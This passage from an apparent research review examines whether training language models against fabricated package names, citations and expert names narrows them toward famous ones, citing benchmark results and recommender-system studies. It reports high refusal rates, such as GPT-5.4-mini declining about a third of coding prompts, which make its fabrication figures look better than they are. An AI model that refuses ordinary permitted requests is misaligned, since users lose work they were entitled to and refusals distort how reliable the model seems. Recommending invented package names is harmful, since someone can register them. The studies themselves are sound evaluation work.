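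For a real name, the loss is −log p, where p is the model's current probability for each piece of the name. This is the usual loss in language-model training, and reducing it makes the name more likely. For a fabricated name, the loss is equivalent to

log(1 + r^k)

Here r is the name's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and k is a setting that controls the strength of the penalty. At the start r is 1, so with k = 1 the downward push on the name's log-probability is 0.5. It drops to about 0.09 once the name is a tenth as likely as before. Training therefore pushes hardest on the fabricated names whose probability has fallen least, and the push weakens as a name becomes less likely.

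The third part applies the usual loss to all the other text, including code and punctuation, to keep the model's output close to the original model's. An early version lacked this part, and the model's coding ability declined severely.

Nothing in this loss preserves the balance between famous and obscure real names. The model writes five answers to each prompt and then trains on them for multiple passes (20 in the main run on the smaller model). Each pass reinforces only the real names that appear in those answers. This is the sampling problem from the previous section, with many updates for each sample. The repetition seems necessary, because a version with a single pass per set of answers still fabricated 13.8% of its names, compared with 4.0% for a version with 14 passes.

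In the 7-billion-parameter model, the fabricated share of names fell from 21.23% to 2.56%, and the average coding score rose slightly. In a 16-billion-parameter model, the fabricated share fell from 27.75% to 6.13%, but the average coding score also fell, from 77.4% to 73.2%.

The researchers also tested the reward for real names and the penalty on fabricated ones separately. In the smaller model, either one alone reduced the fabricated share to about 12%. In the larger model, the reward alone reduced it only to 24.08%, while the penalty alone reduced it to 7.11%. The paper doesn't compare the real names that these versions gave, which would help separate the penalty's effect from the reward's.

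### What the tests could detect

Adaptive Unlearning started from only 20 training prompts, which the researchers chose because the original model answered them with both real and fabricated packages. The test set contained 40 prompts, two reworded versions of each training prompt. The low fabrication rate therefore shows that the training carried over to new wording, but the test did not cover new subjects.

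The prompts came from a collection that Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues built from descriptions of the 5,000 most downloaded packages in each language. In Python, those 5,000 packages make up less than 1% of the registry. Liu and colleagues used prompts from the same collection. Most of these prompts describe something that a popular package does, so a model could lose many obscure package names and still answer the prompts well.

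Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues measured how far training moved the model from its original outputs. In the smaller model, the KL divergence was 1.42 for package questions, about 18 times the 0.08 for code. The researchers take this as a sign that the change was well targeted. But the divergence was 0.99 for general instructions, so the effect wasn't limited to package names.

A large divergence on package questions doesn't by itself indicate narrowing, because divergence measures how much the distribution changed, not which names gained or lost. If 21.23% of a model's answers are fabricated and each answer is a single name, filtering out the fabrications produces a divergence of log(1/0.7877), or about 0.24. The measured value is six times as large, but these answers can list several packages. Filtering answers that each contain six independently chosen names would produce a divergence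 of about 1.43 without changing the relative probabilities of real packages.

However, some of the change did not reduce fabrication. In a separate test, when the researchers increased the number of passes from 14 to 20, fabrication rose from 4.0% to 5.7% and the divergence on package questions grew to 3.01. They call this over-specialization. It could include a loss of obscure real names, but they didn't check.

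The earlier web-framework example gives a little more evidence. Probability moved from two fabricated names to uvicorn and wsgiref, neither of which is obscure. Wsgiref is part of Python's standard library, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used uvicorn in 48% of its answers to the web-server request in Twist and colleagues' study.

These two names rose from near zero to near certainty. In a filtered model, that can happen only if fabricated names previously held almost all the probability. If other real names held a substantial share, training must have reduced that share. The example covers only four names, so it doesn't show which happened.

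The method gives a stronger reason to suspect narrowing. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues induce what they call "a controlled distributional collapse" on prompts that lead to fabrication. A model trained repeatedly on its own outputs tends to lose rare outputs and repeat common ones. The researchers use this normally harmful effect to remove fabricated names, but it could also remove obscure real ones.

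It is unknown whether the collapse removed such names. The paper reports fabrication rates, divergence and coding scores, but not the number of different real packages or their popularity.

### Fabrication and refusals in newer models

Churilov tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on the same prompts. Their fabrication rates of 3.6% to 5.0% are close to the 2024 results for commercial models, but the gap between commercial and open models has disappeared. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested, fabricated 4.8% of its names.

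Churilov suggests that developers' later training methods may have become more alike, but the study can't test this. A lower fabrication rate could also come from better knowledge of real packages. The study didn't measure how popular the real packages were, so it doesn't show whether newer models recommend less popular ones more often.

All five models fabricated package names more often on prompts from recent material than on prompts from older material. For prompts based on package descriptions, the overall rates were 5.44% for packages that had recently become popular and 4.79% for longer-established ones. For questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, the rates were 3.10% for recent questions and 2.28% for older ones. A fabrication penalty would therefore apply somewhat more often to newer subjects, where wrongly preferring established names could do more harm.

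The ranking of the models depends on how refusals are handled. Churilov counts an answer as a refusal if the model declines or returns no usable code. The last column of the table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, that contain a fabricated name.

| Model | Fabricated share of names | Refusals | All answers with a fabricated name | Non-refused answers with a fabricated name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
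| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 1.27% | 2.34% | 2.37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 18.77% | 2.75% | 3.39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 8.11% | 3.39% | 3.69% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 1.97% | 2.66% | 2.71% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 31.51% | 2.15% | 3.14% |

Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of fabricated names but the lowest share of responses containing one, because it refused almost a third of the prompts. When it answered, it was more likely to include a fabricated name than Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek V3.2. A developer who looked only at the second figure would conclude that GPT-5.4-mini was the most reliable model.

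Refusals can also change the tail share without changing how a model ranks real names. In the earlier example with a common request and a niche one, the tail share across both was 29%. Suppose the model refused the niche request and still answered the common one with 90 famous names and 10 obscure ones. It would no longer produce any fabricated names, but the tail share would fall to 10%.

Churilov notes that the prompts GPT-5.4-mini answered may not be typical of the whole set, but it isn't known whether the model refuses niche requests more often. Its high refusal rate also may not result from training against fabrication. Churilov ran the model at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, and some of the Stack Overflow questions may not have needed code.

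## Evidence from citations, expert lists and idea generation

Researchers who study citations and expert lists measure how prominent the real names are, which the package training experiments did not do. Their results can show how strongly models prefer famous papers and people, and how prompts or web search change the names a model gives. Because these researchers test finished models, their results can't show whether a fabrication penalty caused the preference.

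### References from GPT-4o's memory

Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 10,000 papers from leading journals. For each paper, they asked for as many relevant references as the paper had, 274,951 in all. The model couldn't search. Of the 274,497 references it gave, 116,939, or about 43%, matched a record in a large database of papers. Compared with science, medicine and engineering, the share was higher in the humanities and social sciences, partly because scholars there cite older works, which GPT-4o was less likely to invent.

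About 90% of the real references GPT-4o suggested were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share in the papers' own reference lists. In every field, GPT-4o's real suggestions had a higher median citation count than the papers' own references.

GPT-4o gave fewer real references than the human authors did, so it might have started with the best-known ones. To test this, the researchers compared its real suggestions for each paper with an equal number of the most-cited works in that paper's reference list. GPT-4o's suggestions still had more citations in most fields, though the difference wasn't statistically significant in history, philosophy, geography, geology or medicine.

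The model's real suggestions also overlapped between papers 28.7% of the time, and only 8.8% appeared in the given paper's reference list. But the titles GPT-4o suggested were about as close in meaning to the paper as the titles of the human references, so it wasn't just listing famous papers regardless of topic.

About 10% of these real references were in the tail, if the tail means everything outside the most-cited tenth. This figure may be too low because the database check rejected some real references. When the researchers checked 100 references by hand, all 42 that the database had matched were real, but so were 5 of the 58 it had rejected. If all five were outside the most-cited tenth, the tail share would be nearly 20%.

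GPT-4o's developers may have trained it against fabrication, but it still invents more than half of its references, so its preference for famous papers is more likely due to memory than to excessive caution. A suggestion counted as real only if it matched a recorded title almost exactly. GPT-4o can probably reproduce a famous title but may garble one it has rarely read, so some of its attempts to name obscure papers may have been counted as inventions.

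### Invented references that resemble real ones

In an earlier study, *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2024) hid the citations in papers from four AI conferences and asked GPT-4 to suggest works to fill the gaps. Its suggestions favored highly cited papers more than the human authors' citations did, even after the researchers controlled for year, title length, number of authors and venue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had the same bias. The invented references also had much the same characteristics as the real ones. Invented papers have no citation counts, so the resemblance must be in features such as title, year and venue.

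Deleting the invented references would therefore leave a very similar list that is just as biased toward famous papers, which is what the second view predicts.

The effects of training are harder to predict because the model has to apply what it learns to new references. If real and invented references look alike, the model has to tell them apart by how well it remembers each work. It probably remembers obscure works least well, and the first view predicts narrowing in that case.

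In the larger 2025 study, however, GPT-4o's invented references tended to be more recent than its real ones and to have longer titles. Penalizing invented references could therefore teach a model to avoid recent papers with long titles. That would widen two existing gaps, because GPT-4o's real suggestions already had shorter titles than the references people chose and included fewer papers from the most recent years.

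### Newer models and search

Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the same 10,000 papers and prompts. GPT-4o had given no real references for 779 of the papers, compared with 89 for Claude. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell the models' reference lists from human ones by the meaning of the titles. It was right about 83% of the time for GPT-4o and 77% for Claude.

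Claude's lists were thus somewhat closer to human ones, even though it was much less likely to invent a whole list. This counts slightly against the idea that models become more accurate only by sticking to a few famous papers. But the classifier didn't use citation counts, and because the two models come from different developers, training against fabrication is only one of many possible reasons for the difference.

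The preference for famous papers persists. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reported a test of six models on more than 132,000 citations from 1,746 papers at leading language-processing conferences. Each model was given the text around a sentence that cited other work and wrote a replacement for that sentence. The models cited popular and older papers more often than the human authors had.

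The gap was larger for contrasting citations, such as those that set one result against another. For these, human authors more often cited recent, niche work. A famous paper is usually a poor substitute because the author has a particular competing result in mind.

A model can concentrate citations on famous papers while spreading them across more social groups. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarizes research in which models favored highly cited papers and prestigious venues, but had weaker biases by gender, ethnicity and country than actual citations do. Liu and colleagues also found that models were less likely than human authors to cite people close to the author's network of collaborators.

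Search could change which papers a model cites, because it lets the model cite papers it doesn't remember. But a search engine that ranks highly cited papers first could reinforce the model's preference for them. Algaba and colleagues expect search-based tools to largely reproduce the patterns of existing academic search engines.

### Expert lists in physics

Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, created LLMScholarBench, a test of how models recommend physicists. They asked 22 models for the top 5 or top 100 experts, for specialists in a particular field or decade, for early-career or senior scientists, and for physicists similar to a named person. They sent each prompt to 20 of the models twice a day for 31 days, starting December 19, 2025. They had tested the other two, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, over ten days in October.

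The researchers checked the names against the publication records of the American Physical Society and calculated nine measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the 22 models.

| Measure | Meaning | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Share of attempts that the model declined | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Validity | Share of requests that produced a usable list, after up to three attempts | 0.43 | 1.00 |
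| Duplicates | Share of a list made up of repeated names | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Consistency | Overlap between successive lists for the same prompt | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Factuality | Share of names that match an author in the records | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Connectedness | How far the people listed form a single network of co-authors | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Similarity | How alike their careers are in output, citations and length | 0.43 | 0.60 |
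| Gender diversity | How evenly the list is divided by gender | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Gender parity | How closely the list matches the gender balance in the records | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The researchers inferred gender and ethnicity from names. They also divided physicists into four groups by number of citations, from the least-cited half to the top 5%, and calculated diversity and parity across these groups, which comes closer to the tail share. Citation parity ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, so matching the profession would require replacing 56% to 69% of the people on a typical list with people from other citation groups.

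By this measure, the lists represented physicists less well by prominence than by gender. Part of the gap is appropriate because the prompts asked for "leading scientists" and a list of five people can't reflect a whole profession.

The published averages show no clear trade-off between a model's accuracy and the range of physicists it names. Across the 22 models, factuality has a correlation of about 0.2 with citation diversity and about −0.1 with citation parity. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest factuality, at 0.93, and the second-highest citation diversity, at 0.66. As with packages, comparing different models can't isolate the effect of training.

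### Requests for lesser-known scientists

Models did much worse when asked for less established people. When asked for senior scientists, 90% of the names matched the records, and 80% of the recommendations fit the requested career stage. For early-career scientists, these figures were 73% and 15%. The models often named real physicists who had been publishing for too long to count as early-career.

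The checker may overcount invented names because the publication records end in 2020, so a physicist whose first paper appeared later could count as fabricated. It may also miss some invented names, because the researchers accepted a name if anyone in the records had it.

Requests for physicists similar to a named scientist followed the same pattern. When the named scientist was famous, 81% of the suggestions were real if the scientist was a woman and 87% if the scientist was a man. For scientists picked at random, the figures were 69% for women and 62% for men.

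Models can name less prominent people when asked, but less accurately. Espín-Noboa and Méndez changed the top-100 prompt to ask for scientists with fewer than 1,000 citations. Diversity increased, but so did refusals, and a smaller share of the names were real. This fits the first view's premise that obscure names are riskier for a model. However, the model's weights were the same under both prompts, so the comparison shows a trade-off between diversity and accuracy when the prompt changes, not an effect of training.

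Asking for a gender-balanced list also lowered factuality, though it increased gender diversity. Prompts for only women, or only Black scientists, caused some of the largest drops in factuality. A general request for a diverse list improved only gender diversity and did not reliably bring in people with fewer publications or citations. Using demographic diversity as a stand-in for the tail share could therefore hide a narrowing toward famous people, or suggest one that didn't happen.

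Studies of which scholars language models recognize suggest why lesser-known scientists are harder for them to name. According to Espín-Noboa and Méndez, an early study by Sandnes (2024) found no consistent pattern in which scholars GPT-3.5 recognized. A later one, by Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025), tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5, and found that recognition was related to citation counts and uneven across genders and regions. The first view depends on this kind of gap in recognition.

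### Temperature and web search

In Espín-Noboa and Méndez's tests, raising the temperature made the lists vary more from one run to the next but barely changed diversity, parity or the similarity of careers. Most models also gave fewer usable lists and fewer real names, although the Gemini models improved slightly. Lists can therefore vary more without having a larger tail share, since the new names may be fabricated or just as prominent as the old ones.

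The researchers tested web search only with the two Gemini models. Searching reduced the gender and ethnic diversity of the people listed and tended to make their careers slightly more alike. Parity stayed mostly stable, with small declines on some tasks.

The paper's abstract describes search as mainly improving technical quality, but the detailed results are less favorable. About 90% of the names from both models were real without search, and adding it changed this very little. On most tasks, search made usable lists less common and successive lists less consistent. The clearest improvement was in how Gemini 2.5 Pro handled nonsensical requests, such as one for physicists similar to a politician.

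Espín-Noboa and Méndez suggest that web search favors people with a strong online presence, who are often senior or based in developed countries. If a developer added search and a fabrication penalty at the same time, search alone could explain a narrower list afterward.

### Expert lists for different countries

*Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, May 2026), the third paper in the same series, extended the test to 43 models and six disciplines. The prompts presented the user as a doctoral student looking for an advisor or a director looking for new staff, in one of five countries. With three languages and other variations, there were 928,800 queries.

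Prompts set in Japan produced accurate but homogeneous lists. The share of real scholars who worked in the requested country was about 18 percentage points higher for Japan than for Germany, and about 30 points lower for Ecuador than for Germany. The lists for Japan were the least diverse by ethnicity and country, and contained the most prominent scholars.

The apparent trade-off between accuracy and breadth has other possible explanations. A list that correctly names people working in Japan will be less diverse by country, and probably by ethnicity. The researchers also point out that databases can confuse scholars whose Asian names look the same in Latin letters. If a database merges several people into one record, they will look like one unusually productive scholar.

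Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues also measured popularity directly, using the share of recommended scholars in the top third by publications and the share in the top third by citations. The choice of model and prompt together explained 15% of the variation in the publication share and 12% in the citation share. This suggests that models differ only modestly in how prominent their recommendations are, though chance variation in lists of one name also lowers these percentages. All 43 models could still share a preference for prominent scholars.

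List length had a larger effect on whether the names fit the request. Among the real scholars recommended, the share working in the requested field was about 42 percentage points lower in lists of ten than in lists of one. A checker that tests only whether a scholar exists would reward all the real scholars from outside that field.

### Creativity under methods that reduce hallucination

Creativity researchers have studied more broadly whether reducing hallucination makes a model's ideas more conventional. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested three methods that developers can apply without retraining the model: Chain of Verification, Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) and retrieval. In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft. DoLa compares the predictions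 of an early layer with those of a late one and favors words whose probability rises from the early layer to the late one.

The researchers tested models on programming and story writing. In the programming test, models solved problems while avoiding a growing list of techniques, and originality was the share of techniques in a solution that appeared in none of about 30 human solutions. The story test measured how rarely the stories repeated short sequences of words. The table shows changes from each model's usual score.

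| Method | Originality in programming | Variety in stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to 12.5% higher in Llama 1B, 2% to 4% higher in two other models, −3% to +2% in Mistral 7B | About 2% to 8% higher |
| DoLa | Mostly 0.5% to 2.5% lower | About 2% to 8% lower |
| Retrieval | Between −5% and +3%, depending on the model | Not tested |

Methods for reducing hallucination therefore differ in their effects on creativity. Chain of Verification may help because checking a draft leads the model to consider alternatives. Retrieval had little effect, but it searched coding tutorials and documentation, which often didn't match the problems. A better-matched collection might have given the models new ideas.

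These measures are a poor guide to the tail share. The programming measure counts an unusual technique even when the program fails, which is like counting fabricated names toward the variety of a list. The story measure concerns wording, so a model could score well while mentioning only famous people. The methods also leave the weights unchanged, unlike the *HARPO* training described earlier, which lowered creative-writing scores when it rewarded only avoiding hallucination.

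### Shared mechanisms inside the model

In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (November 2026) examined whether the same parts of a model support creativity and hallucination. In each of two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the output of one small component at a time with its average value, which removes the component's response to the particular prompt. They then identified the ten components whose loss most reduced creativity in two story-writing tests.

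Disabling some of these ten components also improved accuracy on two sets of factual questions. The gains were well above those from disabling 200 randomly chosen components, and shorter answers didn't explain them. The rest of the ten didn't have this effect, so a model's creativity doesn't depend entirely on mechanisms that also cause factual errors.

The researchers also compared each model's internal activity when it wrote creative stories with its activity when it wrote ordinary ones. Adding the difference to the model's activity as it answered factual questions made it less accurate, and subtracting the difference made it more accurate. The difference in activity between wrong and right answers pointed in a similar direction.

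This experiment is stronger evidence of a causal link than a comparison of different models, because the researchers changed specific parts of a model and observed the results. It suggests that a fabrication penalty could make a model less inventive by weakening these shared components. But training could also reduce fabrication in other ways, such as improving recall, and the experiment doesn't show which changes training would make.

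Writing a surprising story also differs from naming an obscure package, because a good story can contain invented things but a useful package name has to come from memory. Disabling the components improved overall performance on questions that test memory, so any loss in recalling obscure facts was smaller than the gains on other questions.

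## Evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems suggest films, products or other items to each user, and researchers have studied for years whether they steer people toward what is already popular. This research can show how a mild preference for popular items develops once a system's suggestions shape the data it learns from next, which tests of finished language models can't show. One recent experiment also measured how many different items a language model recommends before and after reinforcement learning.

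### How recommenders come to favor popular items

The most common recommender design is the collaborative filter, which recommends what similar customers bought or liked. It has far more data on popular items because more people have bought or rated them. When an item has only two buyers, the system has almost no data for judging who else would like it, even if a particular customer would love it.

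Training for accuracy adds to the preference for popular items. Suppose developers score a system on predicting the next film a person watches, and the system knows little about that person. A film that 30% of users watch is a much safer guess than one that 1% watch, as in the earlier expected-score example, even though every film in the catalog exists.

Feedback then increases the imbalance. People mostly choose from what they see, and their choices become training data. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, describe a vicious circle in which popular items get more exposure, then more clicks, and more weight in the next version of the system.

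### One feedback loop, step by step

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, studied this loop in a market with two products, A and B. Without recommendations, each customer buys A with probability p. The recommender suggests whichever product has sold more, and tosses a coin if they are level. A customer accepts the suggestion with probability r and otherwise keeps to their own choice. The next customer therefore buys A with probability

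p × (1 − r) + r, if A is ahead

p × (1 − r), if B is ahead

Suppose that p is 0.6 and r is 0.5. Sales start out equal, the coin toss selects B, and the first customer accepts the suggestion. B is now ahead, so the recommender suggests it to the second customer, who has only a 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% chance of buying A. If the second customer also buys B, B's lead grows and the recommender keeps suggesting it. B's share of sales approaches 70% as long as it stays ahead, while A's share approaches 80% if A gets ahead and stays there.

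Both outcomes are more concentrated than the 60 to 40 split in sales that would have occurred without the recommender. B ends up permanently ahead in about 38% of such markets, even though fewer customers prefer it. The result depends on how often customers follow the recommendation. If r were 0.1, they would still buy A 54% of the time when B was ahead, and A would eventually overtake B.

The earlier calculation with small training updates describes a similar loop, but one that runs inside a single training run and needs no customers.

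### More variety for each person, less for everyone

Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated recommender designs that companies use. Some common designs concentrated sales on fewer products, and giving popular items less weight wasn't always enough to prevent this. Yet individual customers could buy a wider range of products than before.

A recommender can broaden each person's choices while narrowing the group's. For example, suppose ten developers each use a different obscure package, and a coding assistant persuades them all to switch to the same three packages. Each developer now uses three packages instead of one, but the group uses three instead of ten. Every developer could truthfully say that the assistant had broadened their choices. *Online Monoculture and the End of the Niche* (2009), a blog post, applies the same argument to people who say that Netflix has shown them films they didn't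 know about.

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports a randomized experiment at a large North American retailer, with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. Collaborative filters made sales more concentrated across a wide range of product categories. The effect was larger when recommendations were based on what other people had bought than on what they had viewed. The range of products each person bought didn't always shrink, and could even grow, but similar customers explored the same new products.

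Niche products sold more with recommendations than without them, but sales of popular products grew by a larger percentage, so the niche products' market share fell. For example, if niche sales rose from 100 to 110 while popular sales rose from 300 to 420, the niche share would fall from 25% to about 21%. Training that improves a language model's recall could similarly lead it to name more obscure packages than before while lowering its tail share.

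The retailer varied the recommendations at random, so this result is strong evidence that the recommendations caused the concentration, though only for collaborative filters at one company. The effect also depends on what people would have used instead. Fleder and Hosanagar point out that a recommender can increase diversity if it replaces a bestseller list. Similarly, an assistant that tends to suggest famous packages might still broaden the choices of a developer who would otherwise have copied the first search result.

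### Retraining and users with unusual tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) examined the added effect of repeated retraining in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They simulated 100 users choosing from a growing collection of items, and compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained after every round of choices. They measured homogenization by how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user. Because people with the same tastes should choose some of the same things, the researchers compared this overlap with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true preferences.

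After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated retraining, it kept growing for every method except random suggestions, but users didn't benefit correspondingly more. The users who benefited least generally had the most excess overlap. Chaney and colleagues suggest that a system with a simplified model of people's tastes may serve those with unusual preferences badly.

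An average over all users can hide popularity bias. Lichtenberg and colleagues describe a measure from Abdollahpouri and others that compares, for each group of users, the popularity of the recommended items with the popularity of the items the group had already chosen. For example, fans of blockbusters and fans of obscure films might both receive the same list of blockbusters, which would suit only the first group. For package names, developers with niche requests would be the group at risk.

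The simulation assumes that preferences never change and that every user picks exactly one item per round, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real services. The contrast between training once and training repeatedly is more useful. A developer who fine-tunes a model once on checked outputs is closer to the first case, while Adaptive Unlearning, which repeatedly trains a model on its own new answers, is closer to the second. Unlike a recommender, though, Adaptive Unlearning uses a registry lookup instead of people's choices.

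### Recommenders built on language models

A language model can recommend films without any data on other users because its training text discusses films. Lichtenberg and colleagues gave four models the viewing histories of people in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and asked for ten films per person. The table compares these models with conventional methods. The first column of figures, calculated from the published scores, shows how many ratings a typical recommended film had relative to a typical film the person had watched. The second shows how often the list included a film the researchers had held back from the person's history.

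| Recommender | Relative popularity | Lists with a correct film |
|---|---|---|
| Same most popular films for everyone | 4.3 | 1.4% |
| Films similar to those watched | 2.6 | 28.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0 | 6.7% |
| Films that similar users watched | 1.9 | 41.1% |
| Claude 1 | 1.8 | 5.7% |
| GPT-4 | 1.5 | 8.1% |
| Claude 2.1 | 1.5 | 5.4% |

Three of the four language models had less popularity bias than either collaborative filter, but all four were much less accurate. The accuracy comparison was somewhat unfair to the language models because they saw only one person's history, while the conventional systems had learned from everyone's ratings. Chaney and colleagues also note that MovieLens uses collaborative filtering to recommend films, so its data probably favor such methods.

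When the researchers asked for niche films and no mainstream blockbusters, all four models chose films less popular than those the person had watched. Accuracy dropped sharply, to 0.5% for GPT-4. The number of unusable suggestions per list of ten rose for GPT-3.5 (from 0.6 to 3.4), GPT-4 and Claude 1, but fell for Claude 2.1. Some of the unusable suggestions may have been real films missing from the collection's 10,000 titles.

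Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026) reported less favorable results in *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs*. They classed the most-watched fifth of films as popular and found that these films dominated language models' recommendations, which served users with niche tastes poorly. When prompts asked for diversity, the models mostly recommended popular films from a wider range of genres.

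The two results are compatible. Lichtenberg and colleagues compared language models with older recommenders, and a language model can be less biased toward popular films than those recommenders and still recommend mostly famous ones. In their test, too, every model's ordinary suggestions were more popular than the films the person had watched.

### Invented items in a feedback loop

In *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026), researchers built a feedback loop from real records of films, books and local businesses. They trained each recommender on the earlier records and divided the later ones into five periods. In each period, the recommender suggested to each active user as many items as that user had actually consumed. The researchers added these suggestions to the records as if the users had chosen them, then retrained the recommender.

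Of the three systems tested, two used GPT-4o to prepare training data, by writing profiles of users or by guessing which unfamiliar items they would like. Both recommended items more popular than the ones users had chosen. The third used OPT-6.7B, an older open model, to generate recommendations freely. It invented 4.07% of the films it recommended, 7.40% of the books and 13.14% of the businesses, but its recommendations were about as popular as users' real choices, or slightly less popular.

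Park and colleagues suggest that invented items may have made the recommendations look more diverse. This is a simpler explanation than the idea that a model needs some freedom to invent in order to avoid popularity bias. An invented restaurant has no customers, so if such items were counted as having zero popularity, deleting them from the business recommendations would raise the average popularity by about 15% without changing any of the real recommendations. The three systems also differ in design and in the language model they use, so we can't tell from comparing them what training against invented items would do.

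Popularity bias grew over the five periods, and the systems did not correct their inventions. In another test, the researchers used users' real choices for half of the added records. Popularity bias and inventions remained, but generally at lower levels. On the film data, by the fifth period the free-generating system found more of the films that users watched, whereas its performance had declined when all the added records were its own recommendations. Independent human choices can therefore weaken a feedback loop even when they make up half of the new data.

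### What a learned reward does to variety

*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on what training does to real names. The researchers fine-tuned a very small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to predict which beauty or sports product an Amazon customer would buy next. They then applied reinforcement learning, using a collaborative filter to score each product the model suggested. The final recommendations contained only catalog products, so the removal of invented items can't explain the results.

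The researchers counted how many different products the model ranked first for at least one customer. They tested two product categories with two ways of encoding products, and the count fell by between 36% and 80% across the four settings. In one setting, it fell from 1,317 beauty products to 837, while the share of customers whose next purchase was among the model's top ten barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. For customers who went on to buy moderately popular products, accuracy fell by roughly 9% to 56% across the settings.

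To find the cause, Li and colleagues split each score into the product's average across all customers and a particular customer's difference from that average. Suppose a face cream averages 5 points and a specialist shampoo averages 3. For a customer with the right kind of hair, the shampoo might score 1.5 points above its average. The cream still scores higher, at 5 to 4.5, although the shampoo is the more personal match.

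The table shows the number of different first choices for one way of encoding products.

| Reward used in training | Beauty | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1,317 | 840 |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 840 |
| Match with the customer's actual purchase | 1,659 | 788 |
| Full score from the collaborative filter | 837 | 169 |
| Product's average score only | 32 | 15 |
| Score with the product's average removed | 1,830 | 699 |

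The random reward left variety almost unchanged, so whether reinforcement learning narrows a model depends on the reward. The reward for matching actual purchases increased variety for beauty products and reduced it slightly for sports. Using the average score as the reward reduced variety far more, and the model's first choices for thousands of customers came from only a few dozen products.

The collaborative filter's own choices were more varied than the model's. When it ranked the catalog directly, it gave 3,407 different first choices for beauty products. A plausible explanation is that the average score pushes the model in the same direction for every customer, while the part of the score specific to each customer pushes it in many directions and is harder to learn.

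A KL penalty gave little protection. Raising β from 0.001 to 0.01 increased the number of first choices from 837 to only 847 for beauty products and from 169 to 192 for sports. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the penalty for narrowing was almost zero at such low values of β.

### A possible loop in software

Gu and colleagues suggest that coding assistants could create a similar loop among programming languages and frameworks. Models write better code with popular tools, so developers who rely on assistants have a reason to choose them. Those developers then publish more code written with those tools, and the next models train on it.

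Their experiments support the first step. DeepSeek-V3's disadvantage in less popular languages grew as the problems got harder. It solved 89% of easy problems in Python and 49% in Erlang, but 59% of hard problems in Python and 5% in Erlang. Popularity doesn't explain all the differences between languages, however. DeepSeek-V3 did better in Go than in C, which ranks higher in the popularity index the researchers used. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 17% of problems in Racket and about 1% in Erlang, although Erlang has more well-known projects on GitHub.

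The study didn't follow developers' choices or train new models on the resulting code, so the rest of the loop is a hypothesis. Gu and colleagues say it is still unclear how much AI adds to the advantages popular tools already had.

If the loop exists, its effect would depend on how much training text comes from people who choose packages independently. Suppose that 25% of the package mentions in training text refer to obscure packages, and that each new model names them only 80% as often as its training text does. If every model learned only from the previous model's output, the share would fall to about 8% after five generations. If half of each new training set came from people whose choices stayed at 25%, the share would level off at about 21%. But people who follow an assistant's suggestions no longer choose independently, so text written by people wouldn't necessarily limit the decline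 this much.

### How far the comparison holds for fabrication penalties

A conventional recommender picks from a fixed catalog, so its choices can shift only among real items. A fabrication penalty also removes invented names from a language model's answers, so the comparison with recommenders applies only to the penalty's effect on the share of less popular names among real names.

The two kinds of training also reward different things. Clicks and purchases depend partly on how many people have already seen an item, whereas a registry lookup gives the same result however many users a package has. A recommendation can also change what people click on next, but it usually doesn't change the result of a lookup. The exception is when someone registers an invented name after a model has suggested it.

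This removes one source of popularity bias, but the model still learns from text that mentions famous names more often, and training can reward only the names the model produces. Neither problem depends on clicks. Homogenization doesn't depend on clicks either, since millions of people can get the same default from one model even if nobody retrains it.

The experiment by Li and colleagues is most relevant when the checker is a language model that scores how likely a name is to exist. This score does not measure whether the name suits the request, so it resembles a product's average score, the reward that led to the fewest different first choices. If the checker gave famous names higher scores, training would push the model toward them on every request. Adding a reward for fit would help only if it outweighed the famous names' advantage, as the face cream and the shampoo show.

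A language model used as a checker could also reintroduce the feedback loop. If it was trained on text that earlier models helped write, the names those models used most would appear more often in its training data, and it might recognize them more reliably. A registry lookup avoids this problem where a registry exists.

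## How to measure the shift

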